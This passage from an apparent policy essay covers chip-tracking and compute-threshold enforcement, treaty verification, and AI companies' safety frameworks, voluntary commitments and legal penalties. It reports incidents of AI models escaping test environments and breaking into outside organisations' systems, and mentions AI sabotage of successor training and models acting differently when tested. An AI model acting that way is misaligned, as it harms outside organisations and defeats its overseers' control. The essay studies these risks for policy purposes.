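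The last method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

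The measurement gives only a maximum distance from the server, so identifying the building a chip is in would take several nearby servers. It also depends on the key staying inside the chip, which is hard to guarantee if the owner has a laboratory and plenty of time. A chip that never replies could be in China, broken or in storage. The measurement also doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in Shanghai may be using one that is in Malaysia, where its owner promised it would be.

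The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since deployed its own tracking technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

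Inspections have a worse record than the Chip Security Act assumes. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 says that smugglers who were warned of a visit have disguised other servers as the missing ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, and lets the Commerce Department choose audits instead of location signals. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to exports from then on. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the bill in November as part of the defence package.

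### Compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶ and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used a 10²⁶ threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

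Developers can estimate the figure before they begin. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need

6 × (10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the European threshold. In Europe the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This is self-reporting, as with a sole proprietor's profits. A cloud provider's records could serve as a check, though a developer that owns its data centres has no such provider.

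Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using just under 10²⁵ operations could match a model that would have needed eight times as many two years earlier. If lawmakers lower the threshold to keep up, they will have to regulate more developers, including universities and small firms, and will lose the advantage of regulating only a few.

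Developers also now spend much more compute after the initial training. They train models further by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and they let models reason for longer before replying. California's threshold counts the further training but not the compute a model uses to answer. Two copies of a model can therefore fall on the same side of the threshold even if one uses a thousand times as much compute to answer. Distillation can also produce a small model that stays below the threshold but keeps much of a larger model's ability.

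Compute thresholds still work reasonably well as a first filter, because compute is easier to measure than danger and a developer planning a very large training run almost certainly knows it is doing so. Thresholds are least reliable for models that are far more capable than their size suggests, which are the models that most need attention.

### Agreements between states

Export controls let one group of countries restrict another. A treaty limiting AI development would have to bind governments that distrust each other. No court could punish a large state for breaking it, so each side would need to detect a breach early enough to respond. The United States and China do not yet have a treaty that limits the training of AI models.

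Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The cluster limit makes sense given the training limit, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But enforcing the cluster limit would require governments to find machines that fit in a single server rack, which is far harder than finding data centres that use as much power as a town.

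Other proposals rely more on the hardware itself to check compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor placed beside each AI chip, inside a casing that reacts to tampering. The processor would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules without revealing the model or its data. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could re-run a sample of the training and confirm that the declared training had taken place.

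All these proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist. Nobody has shown that a chip's security can withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to take it apart. Inspectors would need equipment that both sides trust, and neither will readily accept a device the other has built. Tens of millions of chips already in use lack the new features, so states would have to replace them, fit external monitors or wait for them to wear out.

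The parties would also need to agree on how many chips already exist, and smuggling has made that much harder. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range for China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. As calculated earlier, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A state that concealed a fortieth of that 1.3 million could therefore train a model using 100 times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors might find such a site through its power use or an informer, but they could not use sales records to rule out its existence.

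### What the controls have cost China

Critics of export controls can point to several failures. Smuggled chips supply perhaps a third of China's AI compute, a large Nvidia customer went unexamined for years, and the US government stopped Chinese companies from renting restricted chips only after they had come to rely on doing so.

Even so, the controls have made computing power more expensive and harder to get in China. Buyers who pay one and a half to two times the normal price get only half to two-thirds as many chips for their money, often without the maker's support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the restrictions on machinery make it more expensive for China to manufacture its own chips at scale. It also says that software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.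 If the smuggled chips are a third of China's total, that total was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 9% of the world's stock. American companies would probably have had more compute than Chinese companies even without controls, since they invest more, but Chinese companies would very likely have bought more in an open market than they did.

Chip controls can limit how widely China uses advanced AI even when they cannot stop it from training a particular model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 H100s, about 5% of the number that smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025. No plausible improvement in enforcement would keep a well-funded Chinese laboratory from gathering that many. It is much harder to smuggle enough chips to run dozens of large experiments at once and serve hundreds of millions of users. Like the limits on drug ingredients,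 chip controls only cause a delay, which will probably last until Chinese firms make a chip that developers would choose even if they could buy Nvidia's.

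## AI companies' safety policies and voluntary commitments

Chip controls affect who can train the most capable AI models, but the companies that can train them mostly decide for themselves how carefully to do it. These companies are few, closely watched and rich enough to comply with safety rules, and they have shown restraint in some important cases. Evidence about office workers may still apply to them, because outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company and competition can weaken its promises, much as the convenience of chatbots weakens office rules on AI use.

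### How AI developers differ from office workers

Only about a dozen companies train models near the frontier, the most capable level at a given time, so a regulator could assign a team to each. These companies employ lawyers who know the rules, whereas many workers break AI rules out of ignorance. They can also pay for safety work. A developer with revenue of $3.5 billion a month, slightly less than Anthropic averaged in the first nine months of 2026, could hire 200 safety specialists at $1 million a year each for about 0.5% of that revenue.

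Delay is much more expensive. Suppose two such developers each need two more months to make a new model safe. If one waits alone and loses 10% of its revenue to the other during that time, waiting costs it $700 million. If both wait, neither loses customers, so each might prefer a joint delay to a race but still refuse to wait alone. In the deterrence formula, a close rival raises *b*, the gain from breaking the promise, just as a better chatbot does for a worker.

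Safety regulation of AI developers has an advantage over workplace bans on chatbots. A worker who obeys a ban loses time even if every colleague obeys it too, whereas a developer may lose very little from a safety rule that binds all its competitors. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a safety law without following the proposed rules before they become law.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can test a model only after its release, but developers often use new models in their own work before then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists sabotage by AI systems as a possible route to catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly more risk than its public ones, it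 has promised to publish a discussion of that model within 30 days, but only Anthropic has the evidence to make that decision.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

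The companies deserve some credit for the disclosures, since few scientists admit even to polishing an abstract with ChatGPT. But the victim of a break-in may find traces of it, so a developer that keeps quiet risks exposure. Outsiders have no such evidence when a company skips a safety test or an executive ignores a warning.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards according to what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

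The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was more specific. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability. It would monitor models during training and pause training if one reached that level. The chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need anything stricter.

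On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Version 3.0 still requires the company to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, such as one that could achieve two years of AI progress at the recent pace in one year, and only in certain circumstances.

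| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Equivalent interim measures or a pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | The same | Delay until Anthropic's measures are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | The same | No duty to delay |

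The last row probably describes the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors, each with a 90% chance of being able to demonstrate strong safety measures. The chance that all five can is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and Anthropic would also need "strong evidence" that they can. In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might pause in other cases too, and by July the policy said that the company would "strongly consider pausing".

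Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial had not settled how much they would help a weapon-maker. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described security that could withstand the most capable states as "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

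The company's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. The argument is serious and would apply even to a company that cared nothing for profit. But it is also the most convenient argument for a company that simply does not want to stop, and outsiders cannot tell whether concern for safety or unwillingness to stop is the real motive.

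According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed its promise to pause before it had to keep it. The policy had always allowed revisions, and the company said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, had "not yet arisen". But for someone relying on the promise, withdrawing it is little different from breaking it.

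Anthropic had made several smaller changes before this rewrite. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said such theft contributed little to the dangers in question. OpenAI had reserved similar freedom in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

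The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior when the cost was moderate. To meet its own standard, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and says it did so at reasonable cost. Other developers adopted similar frameworks within months. A voluntary policy can evidently get a company to spend money on safeguards, but nobody has yet seen one stop a company from training its next model while a rival carries on.

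### Scores for earlier promises

Researchers have also checked whether companies kept the promises they hadn't revised. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and eight more followed in September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting the models' limitations.

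In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was little more than half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

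A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with no security. Companies also have a better reason to say little about security than about any other area. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how many promises companies broke, but better evidence that the public could not check, two years later, whether companies had kept the promises they made at the White House.

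A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed, so eight of the 20 signatories had no framework that METR counted. Some of the eight were no longer building frontier models, and none faced a penalty.

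Even a well-resourced company can be late in publishing safety information. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them and had described the early release as experimental. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from a vague term in a commitment. If "release" excludes an experimental version that the public can already use, a company can keep a promise to report on safety at release without publishing anything when the public first gets access.

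### Restraint over hacking and cryptography

Despite this record, developers have sometimes held back things they could have released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic went beyond its written rules in doing so, because no specific threshold in its safety framework required the restriction. The four thresholds in version 3.0 concern biological and chemical weapons (two of them), sabotage by AI, and automated research, and none covers helping people to hack.

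The restriction was probably less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it might seem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, so few customers could have found an equivalent elsewhere. The company could still sell its older models and build relationships with the large organisations that received the new one. On 9 June, about two months later, it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. Had it released Mythos without restrictions, victims of hacking might soon have traced attacks to its product, damaging its reputation.

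In the second case, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The White House was already discussing such discoveries publicly on 3 December 2026. Two days later, the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* without naming the algorithms or disclosing their methods. They had told the US government first, and they judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

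Here the companies had little to gain from publishing. They rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, they could claim credit for the discovery without giving details, and neither could sell the method openly. They have more to gain from continuing the research, which may lead to better models and further discoveries. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause it. In their joint statement, the companies announced tighter access and new safeguards, but no pause. It is too early to say what they will do, but so far they have publicly agreed only to withhold the method, which requires them to give up less than pausing the research would.

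These cases show that AI companies do not always release whatever they can. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it could be overtaken while it waits, which is the situation Anthropic cited when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred to ask for such restraint rather than require it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to submit models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

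On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The text is only a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
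- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes problems

The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

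The deadlines make some failures easy to spot, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But whether a company meets them shows much less about how safe its models are. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on 31 December meets the hiring deadline even if the auditor has not yet examined any models.

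*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a company that fails to meet the Accord's terms faces no stated consequences. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The signatories may still fear displeasing the government, which buys AI, regulates exports, and had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time. A government that puts speed first could use it against a company that delays a model for safety reasons.

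The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. The current text offers limited protection to a company worried about being undercut. It calls for similar procedures among the signatories but sets no standard for how safe a model must be before release, and it does not bind Chinese developers or American companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

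### Penalties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers, defined by training compute and revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which outsiders otherwise cannot see. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

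The developer in the earlier example would gain $700 million by refusing to wait two months. Even if California were certain to catch it, the largest fine for a single violation would have to be 700 times as large to cancel that gain. A court might find several violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone will not make a large developer delay a model. It is more likely to make companies file their reports, because filing costs so little.

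Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strict. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under the statute. The law makes it harder to abandon a promise secretly, but it would not have prevented the February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic announced and explained the same day.

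The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

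For the developer in the example, with revenue of $42 billion a year, 3% is $1.26 billion. That outweighs the $700 million gain if the chance of punishment is above about 56%. If the Commission could also take away the whole gain by ordering the model off the market, a 36% chance would be enough:

700 ÷ (700 + 1,260) ≈ 0.36

In practice the Commission can withdraw the model only in Europe, so the necessary chance is between the two figures. Both are far higher than the odds an office worker faces, but a regulator watching a dozen companies could conceivably achieve them. The Commission would need enough skilled staff to recognise a breach, and the political will to fine American companies despite possible resistance from the US government.

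| Promise or rule | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own safety framework | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Criticism, unless a law makes the promise binding |
| 2023 commitments and Seoul commitments | Researchers and journalists | Criticism |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | No stated penalty |
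| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission | The company must prove in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |

### Auditors and whistleblowers

A large fine has little effect if nobody discovers the breach. Tax authorities solve this problem with reports from employers and banks. For AI companies the nearest equivalents are outside auditors and the companies' own staff.

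How reliable an audit is depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

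Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Anthropic's framework has some protections against lenient reviews. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on companies like it for their income, and they may publish criticism. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and to request a review. But the framework requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it said its models did not yet require a full outside review.

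Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, because experts disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors can more easily establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work, partly to catch misconduct by staff or by AI systems. If auditors could read such records, they could use them to check whether the company had done what it said.

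Staff can notice things an auditor never asks about. The chance that a breach is exposed rises with the number of people who know about it, as with tax evasion in large firms. If 200 employees know of a serious breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 87%. Anthropic used to promise to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because some of the information was very sensitive. By this calculation, 200 people are still enough to make exposure likely, provided that they feel free to speak.

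Employees of AI companies have not always been free to speak out about their employers. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the publicity. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, and lets staff report breaches of its framework anonymously. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem might not qualify. Many employees also own shares that could lose value if they speak out.

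### Whether AI could make compliance cheaper

Convenience usually encourages people to break AI rules, but it might sometimes help them comply. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, argues in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems will soon do much of the work of complying with regulations, such as testing products, monitoring them and writing reports. Rules that would now burden a small developer could then cost almost nothing to follow. The institute suggests that lawmakers could pass some rules in advance and have them take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

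Better AI would reduce a company's temptation to skip a report or a test, because skipping it would save less. This reverses part of the problem of workers and chatbots. The proposal would also answer the complaint that regulation favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers over more revenue.

An AI system can write a convincing risk assessment even if nobody has assessed the risk. AI also makes reports easier to produce, and a regulator that receives ten times as many pages may understand less. Regulators could use AI to read the reports, but they would still need access to the models and records the reports are based on.

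Automation also does little to reduce the largest cost in the example, which comes from delay. Software might cut the price of a safety report from $1 million to $1,000, but a developer that waits two months while its rival sells a better model still loses $700 million. If AI also speeds up research, a two-month wait will put a company further behind than it does now. To reduce the cost of waiting, a government would have to make the rival wait too.
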